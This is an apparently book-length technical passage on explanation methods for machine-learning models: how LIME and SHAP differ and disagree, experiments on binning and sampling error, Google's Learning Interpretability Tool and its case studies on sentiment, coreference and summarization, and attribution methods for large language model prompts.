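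Two methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a lender's score rises by 0.01 for every £1,000 of income, and the average income is £35,000. For an applicant who earns £25,000, the slope is +0.01 per £1,000, while her SHAP share is −0.10 because she earns £10,000 less than average. Both numbers are correct, but the sign-agreement measure would count them as a conflict. For someone who earns £35,000, the share is 0 and the slope is still +0.01 per £1,000.

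LIME reports a slope like this only if the user turns off binning. By default, it compares incomes in the applicant's bin with incomes outside it, so its score for her income would usually be negative too. Changing this setting can therefore reverse the sign of LIME's score for the same prediction.

The results for the gradient methods fit this distinction. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients at points around the input. Gradient times Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, and both multiply gradients by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline. But each of the first two methods consistently disagreed with each of the last two.

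*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead describes a way to train models so that their explanations agree more, with a setting that controls how much disagreement remains. This may spare users some confusion, but two explanations can agree and both be misleading.

### A model with two regions

This can happen with the model of Amoukou and Brunel that switches between two pairs of features. In their experiments it is

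f(x) = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0

f(x) = x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0

The six features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model never uses x₅. The table shows an input for which the output is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.40. LIME's scores are the values it would converge to with default settings and an unlimited number of copies.

| Feature | Value | Part of the output | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
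| x₁ | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| x₃ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| x₄ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| x₆ | −0.3 | Selects the pair | −0.30 | −0.03 |

Both methods give x₃ and x₄ higher scores than x₁ and x₂, although changing x₃ or x₄ alone would not change the output. This happens because both methods include cases with x₆ above zero, which make up half of SHAP's population and 48% of the weight in LIME's fit. The scores in the table contain no sampling error, so more samples would not change this ranking.

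SHAP's attributions are a poor guide to which features the model used for this input. They are defensible as a comparison with the whole population, half of which the model scores using x₃ and x₄.

Amoukou and Brunel measured how often the methods find the right features in three models of this type. For an output that k features contributed to, they counted how many of those features were in a method's top k, leaving out the feature that does the switching. Their own method, R-LOCO (regional leave-out covariates), did much better than SHAP and LIME.

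| What the model adds up in each region | SHAP | LIME | R-LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 41% | 53% | 97% |
| Features, squares and square roots | 30% | 43% | 86% |
| Products of two features | 44% | 44% | 67% |

The 41% for SHAP seems too low. In the first model, an exact SHAP share is three quarters of the feature's value if the model uses the feature for that input, and one quarter if it doesn't. An unused feature therefore outranks a used one only when its value is more than three times as large. If the ranking leaves out x₆, about 80% of the top two should be correct on average. Part of the gap probably comes from how the experiment estimated the shares or counted the hits. SHAP does rank some unused features above used ones, but it may do so less often than the table suggests.

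R-LOCO measures how much the prediction error for each case grows when a feature is left out. It then groups cases with similar patterns and gives each case its group's averages. This requires only a fixed set of inputs and outputs, not access to the model. Its drawbacks are that all cases in a group get the same explanation, and that the scores show how much a feature matters but not the direction of its effect.

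R-LOCO can also miss a region. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model that returns x₂ when x₁ is at least zero and −x₂ otherwise. Leaving out either feature produces the same squared error in both regions, so the method can't separate the regions unless it also records the sign of the error.

The three test models have sharply separated regions, which suits R-LOCO. Amoukou and Brunel also tested R-LOCO on two real datasets, about diabetes and California. They hid the features that each method ranked highest and measured the loss of accuracy. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the California data, it did best for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better for the rest.

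### An experiment on binning and sampling error

Running the same method twice on the same prediction can show how much of a difference between explanations is sampling error. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used such repeats to judge the effect of a routine change to the data. Patel trained a random forest on 1994 US census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then kept the forest fixed but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bin before the forest received it. Patel divided ages into 3, 5 or 10 bins, either of equal width or with about equal numbers of people. With three bins of equal width, everyone under about 41 became 29.2 years old.

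Patel ran Kernel SHAP and LIME several times to explain the predictions for the same 120 people before and after each change. LIME's own binning was turned off because it would have divided age into bins even in the original data. The table shows the typical change in the score for age, divided by the typical difference between two runs of the same method on the original data.

| Age bins | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
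|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.1 |

The change in SHAP's score always exceeded its sampling error, but the change in LIME's did so only with three bins. A ratio below 1 means that a user who compared two ordinary runs couldn't tell the effect of binning from noise. Binning may still have affected LIME, and Patel could detect very small changes by using the same random draws before and after binning.

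To compare the two methods, Patel divided each score by the total size of all scores for that person. On this scale SHAP's change was 3.0 to 14.1 times LIME's, while LIME varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between repeats. The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. Rerunning LIME changed its ranking more than binning did. Someone who compares the sizes of the scores could therefore reach a different conclusion even when the top of the list looks the same.

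The predictions were also fairly stable. At most 5.8% of the 120 people moved to the other class, and the forest's overall accuracy barely fell. But in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the bins, the predicted class stayed the same while SHAP's score for age changed by an amount that sampling error alone would rarely produce. A company that checks only accuracy after changing its data processing would miss these changes in the explanations.

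Patel warns against concluding that LIME is the more robust method. The forest itself was fixed, but the forest combined with the binning step is a different model. For Kernel SHAP, Patel proves that explaining this combined model is the same as explaining the original forest for a person with a binned age, against a background of people with binned ages. The change in SHAP's scores may therefore correctly reflect a real change in the input. In a smaller test on 60 people, Patel also trained a new forest on binned data. SHAP's scores again changed more than LIME's, but the forest's internal numbers had also changed.

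Patel offers three possible reasons for the difference between the methods, which the experiment cannot separate:

- SHAP's shares must add up to the prediction minus the baseline, so they have to change when the prediction does. The constant in LIME's surrogate can absorb such a change.
- Binning turns a smooth range of ages into steps, and LIME's straight line may average over them.
- LIME's larger sampling error may hide a real effect.

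Kernel SHAP also used 60,000 model inputs per explanation (1,500 groups of features with 40 background people each), while LIME used 5,000. This difference may account for part of LIME's extra noise. All of these results come from one feature, one dataset and one type of model.

Checking LIME's local fit would not have revealed the change. Its median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout, even when the score for age changed by more than its sampling error. Turning LIME's own binning back on raised the median R² to about 0.62, but the surrogate was then fitting binned features instead of the original ones. Patel therefore warns that R² does not show that an explanation is correct. The fact that SHAP's shares add up does not show this either, because they add up by construction.

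### The trade-offs

Whether LIME or SHAP needs less computation depends on the model. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), a fairness study, notes that LIME needs more computation than versions of SHAP designed for particular models, such as TreeSHAP. For a black-box model, Kernel SHAP can need more than LIME, as it did in Patel's experiment. The 2023 study also found SHAP more stable than LIME when it trained a classifier to guess people's protected group from the explanations of a model's decisions.

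LIME also returns a surrogate model, which SHAP does not. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) lists being able to try other values in this surrogate as an advantage. However, the surrogate's predictions are only as good as its fit to the original model, and a user who can run the original does not need them.

| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a score | Effect of a feature in a weighted neighbourhood of the input; a slope if the bins are off | Share of the difference between the prediction and a baseline |
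| Do the scores add up to the prediction? | Not in general, even with the surrogate's constant | Yes, together with the base value |
| Repeatability | Varies between runs | Kernel SHAP varies if it samples groups; TreeSHAP gives the same result every time |
| Computing cost | 5,000 model runs by default | High for Kernel SHAP with a large background sample; low for TreeSHAP |
| Settings to choose | Kernel width, bins, number of copies and number of features | Baseline or background data, interventional or conditional version, output to explain and, for Kernel SHAP, number of samples |
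| Interactions | Averaged into single scores, with weights that depend on the kernel | Divided among the features; separate interaction values are available |
| Sparsity | The user can limit the explanation to a few features | Every feature gets a share, though many may be close to 0 |

LIME suits a user who wants a short list of the words or image patches that a prediction depends on near a given input. Its list can expose an obvious fault, such as a classifier's reliance on the word "Posting", even if the sizes of the scores are unreliable. LIME is worth running several times, with more than one kernel width.

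SHAP suits a user who wants to know why a prediction differs from a stated baseline, such as the average applicant, and who needs the feature contributions to sum to that difference.

Neither method suits an applicant who wants to know what would change her score, which still takes a counterfactual.

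## LIT used on sentiment, coreference and summarization models

An applicant has to try different inputs to find out what would change her score, and a researcher has to do the same to check whether an attribution is right. LIT makes these counterfactual edits easy and shows them alongside the attribution scores and the rest of the dataset. Tenney and colleagues built it for people who analyse language models, who otherwise had to switch between separate tools or adapt research code, which could take days.

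Tenney and colleagues tried LIT on three models. One classifies film reviews, one works out whom a pronoun refers to, and one summarizes news articles.

### Modules and selections

LIT's screen consists of modules, each with its own display and controls.

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Data table | Lists the examples, with search, sorting and filters |
| Embeddings | Plots the examples as points, so that those the model represents similarly lie close together |
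| Scalar plot | Arranges the examples by a number, such as a predicted probability |
| Predictions | Shows the model's output for one example |
| Salience maps | Colours the words of one example by their attribution scores |
| Datapoint editor | Lets the user change an example and save the changed copy |
| Counterfactual generator | Makes changed copies automatically |
| Metrics table | Computes accuracy and similar measures for the dataset or any part of it |
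| Confusion matrix | Counts the examples by true class and predicted class |

A shared selection of examples links the modules. PAIR (People + AI Research), the Google group that develops LIT, describes two levels of selection in its *UI Guide*. The current selection can contain many examples, and the primary selection is the one among them that the user is studying closely.

When a user clicks the confusion matrix cell for negative reviews that the model classified as positive, the data table highlights those reviews, the metrics table computes results for them, and the salience maps explain the prediction for the first one. The user can move to the next review with arrow buttons. The user can also save the group as a named subset, called a slice, and compare the model's accuracy on it with its accuracy on the rest of the data.

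When a user edits an example, LIT keeps the original and saves the edited copy as a new example. It records which example the copy came from and can show the two side by side. The user may also have to correct the label. If "this movie is good" becomes "this movie is terrible" but keeps its positive label, a correct prediction of negative will count as an error in the metrics table.

One of LIT's automatic generators replaces a chosen word throughout the dataset, and another translates a text into other languages and back to get a paraphrase. PAIR's *Components and Features* also describes an adversarial generator called Ablation Flip, which drops words to try to change the prediction. It resembles the greedy method that Ribeiro and colleagues compared with LIME.

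### Negation in film reviews

Tenney and colleagues first tested how well a sentiment classifier handles negation. The classifier was based on BERT, a language model from Google, and the test sentences came from film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative. They searched the data table and found 56 sentences with the word "not". The metrics table showed that the classifier got all 56 right.

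A perfect result on 56 sentences does not establish that a classifier handles negation, since it can ignore "not" and still be right if the other words in the sentence are enough to predict the answer. The result is also compatible with a true error rate of about 5%.

The researchers therefore looked at one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The salience maps suggested that "not" and "ultimate" were important, but they didn't show whether the model treats "not" as cancelling the praise in "ultimate" or as a bad sign wherever it occurs. The researchers made two edits to test this.

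| Sentence | Prediction |
|---|---|
| It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie. | Negative |
| It's the ultimate depression-era gangster movie. | Strongly positive |
| It's not the worst depression-era gangster movie. | Mildly positive |

The first edit shows that the negative prediction depended on "not", but this fits both explanations, because removing a word with a negative score would also raise the total. The second edit is more informative because, if the model just added up a score for each word, replacing "ultimate" with "worst" should have made the prediction more negative, unless the model rates "worst" above "ultimate". Testing "It's the worst depression-era gangster movie" could rule that out. If the model rated that sentence strongly negative, "not" would lower the score before "ultimate" and raise it before "worst". No sum of separate word scores can do that, just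 as no sum of separate scores for income and credit history can reproduce the AB term in the loan model.

PAIR's tutorial *Salience Maps for Text* compares four versions of a film review. A sentiment classifier rates both "a sometimes tedious film" and "a often tedious film" as negative. With "exciting" instead of "tedious", it rates both as positive, and is slightly more confident about "often exciting" than "sometimes exciting". The adjective therefore decides the class in these examples. Yet when "often" replaces "sometimes" in the original "tedious" review, LIME's score for the adverb changes sign, although the predicted class stays the same.

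In PAIR's *Exploring a Sentiment Classifier*, a later version of the same demonstration, the result on negation is no longer perfect. The search finds 67 sentences with "not", and the BERT classifier gets 61 of them (91%) right. This is slightly better than its accuracy on the whole dataset, so negation does not seem to be a special weakness. PAIR concludes that the model handles negation correctly, but that is too strong, since the model made six errors and PAIR tested only one edited sentence. A better test would remove "not" from all 67 sentences, have people label the results, and count how often the model's prediction changes when it should.

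Editing the input also helps when attribution methods disagree. In PAIR's salience tutorial, a classifier correctly labels a review of an actress's performance as negative. Integrated Gradients gives "actress" and "her" positive scores, which suggests they contributed to the negative prediction, while LIME gives them small negative scores. PAIR changed the words to "actor" and "his", and the model made the same prediction with about the same confidence.

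This doesn't show which method was right, because LIME estimates the effect of removing "actress", while the edit replaces it with "actor". The word could matter because it indicates that the sentence is about acting, which "actor" does too. The edit is the relevant test for sexism, but PAIR rightly limits its conclusion to this one review. The next step would be to swap the gendered words in every review, which LIT's word replacer can do.

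Two models can have similar salience maps and make different predictions. Tenney and colleagues compared two sentiment classifiers, using the confusion matrix to find reviews on which they disagreed. For one of these reviews, a gradient method highlighted the same words for both classifiers, but one of them got the answer wrong. The maps showed which words the models' outputs were sensitive to, but not how each model interpreted them.

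### Pronouns and occupations

The second case is coreference, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. In "The technician told the customer that she had finished the repair", "she" refers to the technician, but a model that associates technicians with men might choose the customer instead.

Tenney and colleagues tested a coreference model on the Winogender dataset. Each sentence mentions a person by occupation, another participant, and a pronoun that refers to one of them. The sentences come in versions that differ only in the pronoun. The researchers used LIT's scalar plot to select occupations in which fewer than 25% of US workers are women, then divided the sentences by pronoun and by the person it referred to. When the pronoun referred to the person with the occupation, the model was correct 83% of the time for male pronouns and 37.5% for female ones.

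An attribution for one sentence could not have established this. It might give "she" a high score, but any good coreference model has to use the pronoun. Changing "she" to "he" in the editor would show whether gender alone changes the answer in that sentence, but the slice is needed to show that the errors form a pattern.

The pattern is probably not due to chance. If the two groups of sentences were equal in size, the smallest they could be is 24 sentences each, with 20 correct answers in one and 9 in the other. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap even in groups that small. Tenney and colleagues also had a reason to look at this slice before they saw the result. A user who searches many slices without such a reason needs to be more careful, because a test at the usual 5% level would flag about five slices in 100 even if the model were equally accurate on all of them.

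These two percentages alone don't prove that the model links particular jobs with men, because it might handle female pronouns badly in general. Telling the two apart requires a comparison with occupations where most workers are women, since a model with stereotyped associations should do better with female pronouns there. The slice also doesn't show where the model learned any such association, or how often it causes errors in ordinary text, which is less neatly ambiguous than Winogender.

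### A wrong phrase in a summary

The third model was T5, a Google model that turns one text into another. Tenney and colleagues used it to summarize news articles. They plotted the summaries by ROUGE score, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, and picked one with a middling score. That summary contained the incorrect phrase "alastair cook was replaced as captain by former captain".

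LIT's language modelling module showed that T5 had given the word "by" a probability of 28.7% at that point. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had learned this phrase from its training data. Attribution scores for the article's words can't show this, because they describe only how the output depends on the input.

LIT's search component compared T5's internal representation of the example with those of the training examples and retrieved the 25 closest. In these, "captain" occurred 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. Tenney and colleagues take this to suggest that T5 had a strong prior tendency towards the phrase.

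This is the weakest evidence of the three cases. The search looks for similar examples, so it would be expected to find articles about captains whether or not they caused the error. The counts also have no baseline, such as counts of the same words in other sports articles on which T5 made no mistake. The direct test would be to remove these 25 examples, retrain the model, and see whether the phrase disappears. LIT's search makes it easy to find a plausible cause, but LIT works only with models that are already trained, so confirming the cause takes other tools.

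### How one interface fits many models

LIT's two main parts are a Python server, which holds the models and datasets, and a browser client, which displays the modules. When a user edits a review, the client sends the new text to the server, which runs the model and returns the prediction. The server also stores predictions so that several modules can use the same one without rerunning the model.

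LIT handles models that range from a classifier with one text field to a system that labels every word. It does this with a typed description, called a spec, of each model's inputs and outputs and each dataset's fields. For the film reviews, the input would be a text segment and the output a set of class probabilities, together with the name of the data field that contains the correct label. The metrics component looks for any output of the "class probabilities" type, finds the matching label, and computes the accuracy, so it needs no code specific to film reviews. LIT shows a module only if the model provides what the module needs.

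To add a model, a user writes a short Python class with the two descriptions and a function that returns predictions. The model can run on another company's server. A user who has only a file of stored predictions can load it, but edits and LIME won't work because both need predictions for new inputs.

The loan model 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.60AB would need three yes/no inputs and one numerical output. LIT could then draw partial dependence plots, which show how the output changes as one feature changes. For an applicant with neither a steady income nor a long credit history, the plots would show that no single change brings her score up to a cut-off of 0.50. Changing both entries in the datapoint editor would bring her score above the cut-off, but she or the lender has to think of trying that combination.

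### LIME and SHAP inside LIT

The spec also determines which attribution methods are available.

| Method | What the model must provide |
|---|---|
| LIME | Predictions for altered texts |
| Gradient norm | Tokens, and the gradient for each one |
| Gradient times Input | The same, plus the numbers that represent each token |
| Integrated Gradients | The same, plus the ability to accept altered numbers as input |
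| Kernel SHAP | Predictions for table rows whose columns are all categories or numbers, with none optional |

LIT has to work with any modelling software, so it doesn't compute gradients itself, and the model's own code must return them. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that methods like Integrated Gradients therefore take more work to set up in LIT than in a tool built for one framework.

For text, LIT's version of LIME makes copies of the input with words removed or masked, and the surrogate model's coefficients determine the colours in the salience map. The user can set the number of copies, the kernel width, the masking token and the class to explain. Because LIME is slow, LIT lets users stop it from running automatically with every new selection.

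The user can also fix the seed of LIME's random number generator. Every run then gives the same explanation, but this only hides the sampling error.

PAIR warns that LIME's scores often can't be compared with those of the gradient methods, because LIME scores whole words and the gradient methods score the model's tokens, which may be parts of words. The gradient norm measures only the size of a token's influence, so it can't show whether the token counted for or against the class. The two simpler gradient methods can also give an important token a score near zero if small changes no longer affect the model's output. PAIR advises users to compare several methods and to treat salience as a source of hypotheses to test with edits or subsets of the data.

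On tabular data, LIT runs Kernel SHAP on a group of examples. PAIR's *Tabular Feature Attribution* demonstrates this with a model that predicts a penguin's species from six features, such as its body mass, its sex and the island where it lives. By default, LIT explains a sample of 30 penguins. PAIR found that LIT became noticeably slower above about 30 and had difficulty with more than 50. A table gives the mean, minimum, median and maximum SHAP values for each feature. The user can also split the data, for example by sex and island, to get a separate table for each group.

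The mean can mislead because positive and negative shares cancel out. For the loan model, with the whole population as the baseline, income and home ownership both have a mean and median of 0, and only the minimum and maximum show that income matters. The colours may also confuse readers because LIT's table uses blue for positive values and red for negative ones, the reverse of SHAP's own plots.

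### Limits and related tools

In 2020, LIT's interface could handle about 10,000 examples at once. PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions* now gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000, depending on the server and the user's computer. Users with larger datasets have to load a sample, which may contain too few cases of a rare problem. The basic server also has no access controls, so anyone who can reach its web address can see the data and query the models. A bank or hospital would have to add its own protection.

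LIT's direct forerunner was the What-If Tool, also from Google. In *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, Wexler and Tenney (2020) describe it as a way to probe classification and regression models as black boxes, and say that language models needed more. PAIR's *What-If Tool* lists these two task types as the ones the tool supports. A user can edit a case and see the new prediction, or search the dataset for a case with a different outcome. The tool has no equivalent of LIT's modules for generated text or labelled words.

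Tenney and colleagues consider Errudite the tool most similar to LIT. It is also an interface for studying the errors of language models, and it includes a small programming language for writing rules that change texts. Users can apply a rule to a whole collection and measure the effect. This suits users who already have a precise hypothesis, such as that a model fails when a question contains a certain kind of phrase. LIT offers more kinds of display and is easier to extend to new tasks.

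AllenNLP Interpret focuses on explaining one prediction at a time. It is closely integrated with AllenNLP, a library for language models, which gives it easier access to a model's internals. A user who wants to check a pattern across a dataset needs another tool.

Captum and InterpretML are general-purpose tools. Captum is part of the PyTorch framework, and people typically use it by writing code. For example, *IMDB TorchText Interpret* is a Captum notebook that loads a classifier of film reviews and runs Integrated Gradients on its predictions. A comparison by Salesforce, which makes a competing toolkit, lists LIME and SHAP for tabular data in both Captum and InterpretML. Such libraries are usually more convenient than LIT for computing attributions for thousands of cases or as one step in a larger program. LIT is better for moving quickly between an explanation, an edit and a slice of the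 data, especially when the user doesn't yet know what to look for.

### Releases and maintenance

LIT began as a text-only tool. Version 0.4 added support for tables and images in November 2021, according to the project's mailing list, PAIR's *lit-annoucements*. A year later, in *LIT v0.5 Release*, Wang (2022) announced SHAP values for tables and a new name, the Learning Interpretability Tool, to reflect the wider scope. Version 1.0 followed in September 2023, and version 1.2 extended salience maps to large language models that generate text.

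The project's home page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool*, still describes LIT's support for tables and images as preliminary, but PAIR's feature guide presents LIT as a replacement for the What-If Tool on tabular data.

LIT version 1.3.1 was released on 20 December 2024 (Google, *lit-nlp 1.3.1*, 2024). Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, still listed it as the newest version at the start of December 2026 and counted 6,641 downloads in the previous month (*lit-nlp*). Downloads include automated installations, so the number of users is probably smaller.

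LIT is still available but seems to be only lightly maintained. The project's GitHub front page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, describes it as "under active development by a small team", but it has gone two years without a release. Ecosyste.ms recorded a later update to the code on 11 May 2025, along with 124 open issues. By August 2026, PAIR had archived two of its other tools, Facets and LLM Comparator, but not LIT. The current release dates from 2024 and requires a version of the SHAP package older than 0.46 and a version of NumPy, the standard Python package for numerical work, older than 2.0.

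## LIT used on the prompts of large language models

The film-review classifiers in LIT's demonstrations had only two possible outputs. A large language model, such as Google's Gemma or Gemini, can generate text of any length and content in response to a prompt, so a user who wants an explanation must first choose which part of the text it should cover.

The model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and what it has already written:

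p(y_t | prompt, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Each step is a classification with a very large number of classes. Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that any attribution method for classifiers can therefore explain a single token. But a 200-token reply to a 3,000-token prompt would have 200 explanations, with over 600,000 scores in total. The prompt can also affect the end of a reply indirectly, by affecting its beginning.

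### Sequence Salience

Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, describe a LIT module for debugging prompts. The user enters a prompt, the model replies, and the user clicks the part of the reply they want explained. LIT then colours all the text before that part, with darker colours for text that influenced it more. The user can also type in a reply that the model did not give, to see which parts of the prompt influence it.

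The scores come from gradients. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, called its embedding. Sequence Salience takes the selected text as given and computes its loss:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | all the text before y_t)

The sum runs over the selected tokens. The loss is 0 if the model was certain to write them, and it grows as they become less likely. The gradient for an earlier token is a list of slopes, one for each number in its embedding, which show how fast the loss changes when that number changes slightly. The module offers two ways to turn the slopes g_k and the embedding numbers e_k into one score:

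Gradient norm = √(Σ g_k²)

Gradient times Input = Σ g_k · e_k

If an embedding had two numbers, 1 and 2, with slopes of 0.3 and −0.4, the gradient norm would be 0.5 and Gradient times Input would be 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the scores of all earlier tokens, so the user can get a new map soon after each edit.

LIT adds up the token scores within each word, sentence, line or paragraph. This makes the scores for a long prompt easier to read, but it inflates the scores of long segments. With the gradient norm, a sentence of ten tokens that score 0.1 each gets the same total as a single word that scores 1.0. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments may look too important, but say this was not a major problem in the cases they tried. A user can check for this effect by switching to single words.

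### A wrong recommendation from a menu

In one case, a developer wants a model, Gemma, to recommend dishes to restaurant customers. The prompt contains three worked examples, each listing what a person likes and dislikes, a dish, an analysis of the dish and a recommendation. The developer tests the prompt with quiche Lorraine and a customer who likes cheese but can't eat eggs. Gemma's analysis correctly mentions the eggs, but its recommendation is "You might not like it, but it's worth trying."

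The developer sets LIT to show whole sentences and clicks the recommendation. According to *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, a Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial based on the same case, the darkest line is the instruction at the top of the prompt. The analysis lines of the three examples are the next darkest, especially the one about onion soup. That line states that the soup contains onions, which the person in the example dislikes, but the line below it still recommends the soup. After the developer corrects that recommendation and reruns the prompt, the model gives a suitable recommendation for the quiche.

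The new reply is the evidence for the diagnosis. Only one line of the prompt changed, so that line affected the reply. The map had highlighted the line above the error, and the developer had to notice the contradiction. The map also looked largely the same after the correction, probably because the model relies on the onion soup example whether or not it is correct.

One corrected reply is weak evidence. A better test would run both prompts on many customers and dishes, and count how often each version recommends something the customer can't eat. It would also change the recommendation in another example, to check whether the onion soup line matters more than the others. The case is a demonstration with a planted error, so it doesn't show how often salience maps lead developers to errors they don't know about.

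Two other cases in the tutorial show that the map and the reply can be only loosely connected. In one, the developer adds two principles to the prompt, including that the recommendation should be clear about dietary restrictions, and then moves them from before the examples to after them. In the other, Gemma has to subtract $105 from $1,000 and answers $995, so the developer removes some calculator annotations that might be causing the error.

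| Change to the prompt | Salience map | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Onion soup recommendation corrected | Largely the same | Now correct |
| Principles moved | Very different | Similar advice, but shorter |
| Calculator annotations removed | More focused on the relevant numbers | Still wrong |

Tenney and colleagues concede that most salience methods do not causally predict what a model will do, so a sharper salience map doesn't mean the model will give a better answer.

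### Models that LIT can explain

Computing gradients requires access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Sequence Salience includes ready-made code for the downloadable models Gemma, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2. Google's *Using LIT with Gemma* explains that the Gemma model with two billion weights runs on a free online graphics processor, while the seven-billion version needs a paid one.

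Companies offer many of the most capable models only through an API, a connection that accepts a prompt and returns a reply. Google's *LLM prompt debugging with the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) on GCP* shows how to connect LIT to Gemini through its API. Users can edit prompts, generate variations automatically, compare replies side by side and compute ROUGE scores for a whole dataset, but they can't use Sequence Salience. In the menu example, they could still correct the onion soup line and see the new reply, which was the more informative step.

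The same guide sets a default limit of 512 tokens for the prompt and reply together on models that users host themselves. Many real prompts are far longer, though users can raise the limit. Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT*, last updated in January 2026, still recommends the tool for work on prompts.

### LIME and SHAP on prompts

LIME and SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they can work through an API, with parts of the prompt as the features. However, both methods need a number to explain, and a large language model's output is text.

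Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compare several ways to get one. If the model reveals its probabilities, the number can be the average log probability of the original reply, given the altered prompt:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) · Σ log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x)

Here x is the altered prompt and y is the original reply, which has ℓ tokens. If the model returns only text, the number has to measure how similar the new reply is to the original.

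The choice of similarity measure can change the explanation. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes TokenSHAP, which removes random sets of tokens from the prompt and compares the replies by the words they contain, giving more weight to distinctive words. Measures based on shared words can miss the meaning. For example, if the original reply is "You cannot eat this dish", a simple count of shared words, where 1 means identical, gives the opposite advice, "You can eat this dish", a score of 0.80. "This contains eggs, so avoid it" scores only 0.18, although it gives the same advice as the original.

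Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log probabilities where they are available, because the resulting explanations also did well on other measures. Otherwise they suggest BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context and gave the explanations most similar to those from log probabilities. Yet 88 machine-learning practitioners who saw both kinds of explanation tended to think the BERTScore version was more faithful, a result that shows which explanations people find convincing.

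The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values doesn't determine which game to use, and choosing a similarity measure is part of that choice. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) reports no knowledge of a well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text.

### The cost in model calls

Every altered prompt requires another call to the model, and API users pay for each call. The table gives approximate numbers for a prompt divided into 100 segments.

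| Method | Calls to the model |
|---|---|
| Removing one segment at a time | 100 |
| C-LIME, with ten altered prompts per segment | 1,000 |
| LIME with its default setting | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 10^30 |

C-LIME, developed by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, is a version of LIME that removes only a few segments at once, so the altered prompts stay close to the original. They also reduce the number of calls to the model by scoring whole sentences first and then dividing only the most important ones into phrases or words. For a prompt of 50 sentences with 20 words each, scoring every word with C-LIME would take 10,000 calls. Scoring the sentences takes 500, and a second round that splits the top three into words takes another 1,070.

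These methods were tested by removing the highest-ranked parts of the input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. For a small model that summarizes news, C-LIME scored 14.7 and the SHAP package's standard method for text scored 10.7. For a model that answers questions about a passage, the scores were 61.2 and 59.4. The simplest method, removing one segment at a time, scored 14.1 and 59.9, better than the SHAP package in both tests. It did worse than the SHAP package on the largest model, which had 20 billion weights.

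*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) applies a LIME-style method to GPT, Llama and Claude models, in some tests with only 30 altered prompts. That may be enough for a short question like "What is the meaning of life?", but a linear surrogate for a prompt with 100 segments has more coefficients than 30 replies can determine.

### Prompts with missing words

Deleting words from a prompt produces unusual text. If the model replies that it doesn't understand, every deleted word may look important, although the model was reacting to the broken sentence. Removing a complete worked example from the menu prompt, rather than a single word such as "not" or "eggs", avoids this because the remaining text still reads naturally.

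*LIME-LLM* (2026) describes a version of LIME in which a language model fills each gap with fluent text. Its ROC-AUC, which measures how well the scores separate important words from unimportant ones, was 34% to 135% higher than standard LIME's. The 135% gain is less impressive than it sounds because standard LIME did worse than chance on that task. ROC-AUC can't exceed 1, so LIME must have scored below 0.43, while a random ranking would score 0.5. The method was designed for classifiers, so the result may not carry over to open-ended replies.

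Fluent replacements also change the question, as when PAIR replaced "actress" with "actor" instead of deleting it.

### Combinations of words

A single score per word can't show the effect of words in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review that says an actress's performance "never fails to impress". Methods like SHAP give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, although each word is normally negative. SPEX instead looks for combinations, and it can handle inputs with about 1,000 parts, compared with about 20 for earlier methods that did this.

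SPEX writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible combination. For the loan model 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.60AB, let a be −1 if the applicant has a steady income and +1 if she doesn't, and define b in the same way for a long credit history. Then

score = 0.35 − 0.25a − 0.15b + 0.15ab

Three features give eight possible terms, but the four that involve home ownership are 0. SPEX relies on the same pattern at a larger scale. A prompt of 1,000 words has 2^1000 possible terms, but usually only a small number matter. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, to choose which words to hide. It can then identify the large terms without trying every combination.

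This still takes about 20,000 calls for 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number by a factor of about ten with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large combination matters, the smaller combinations within it usually matter too. ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees, which are good at finding such patterns, to the model's outputs for randomly masked inputs, then extracts the important terms from the trees. On four datasets, its explanations predicted the outputs for new masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear surrogate did.

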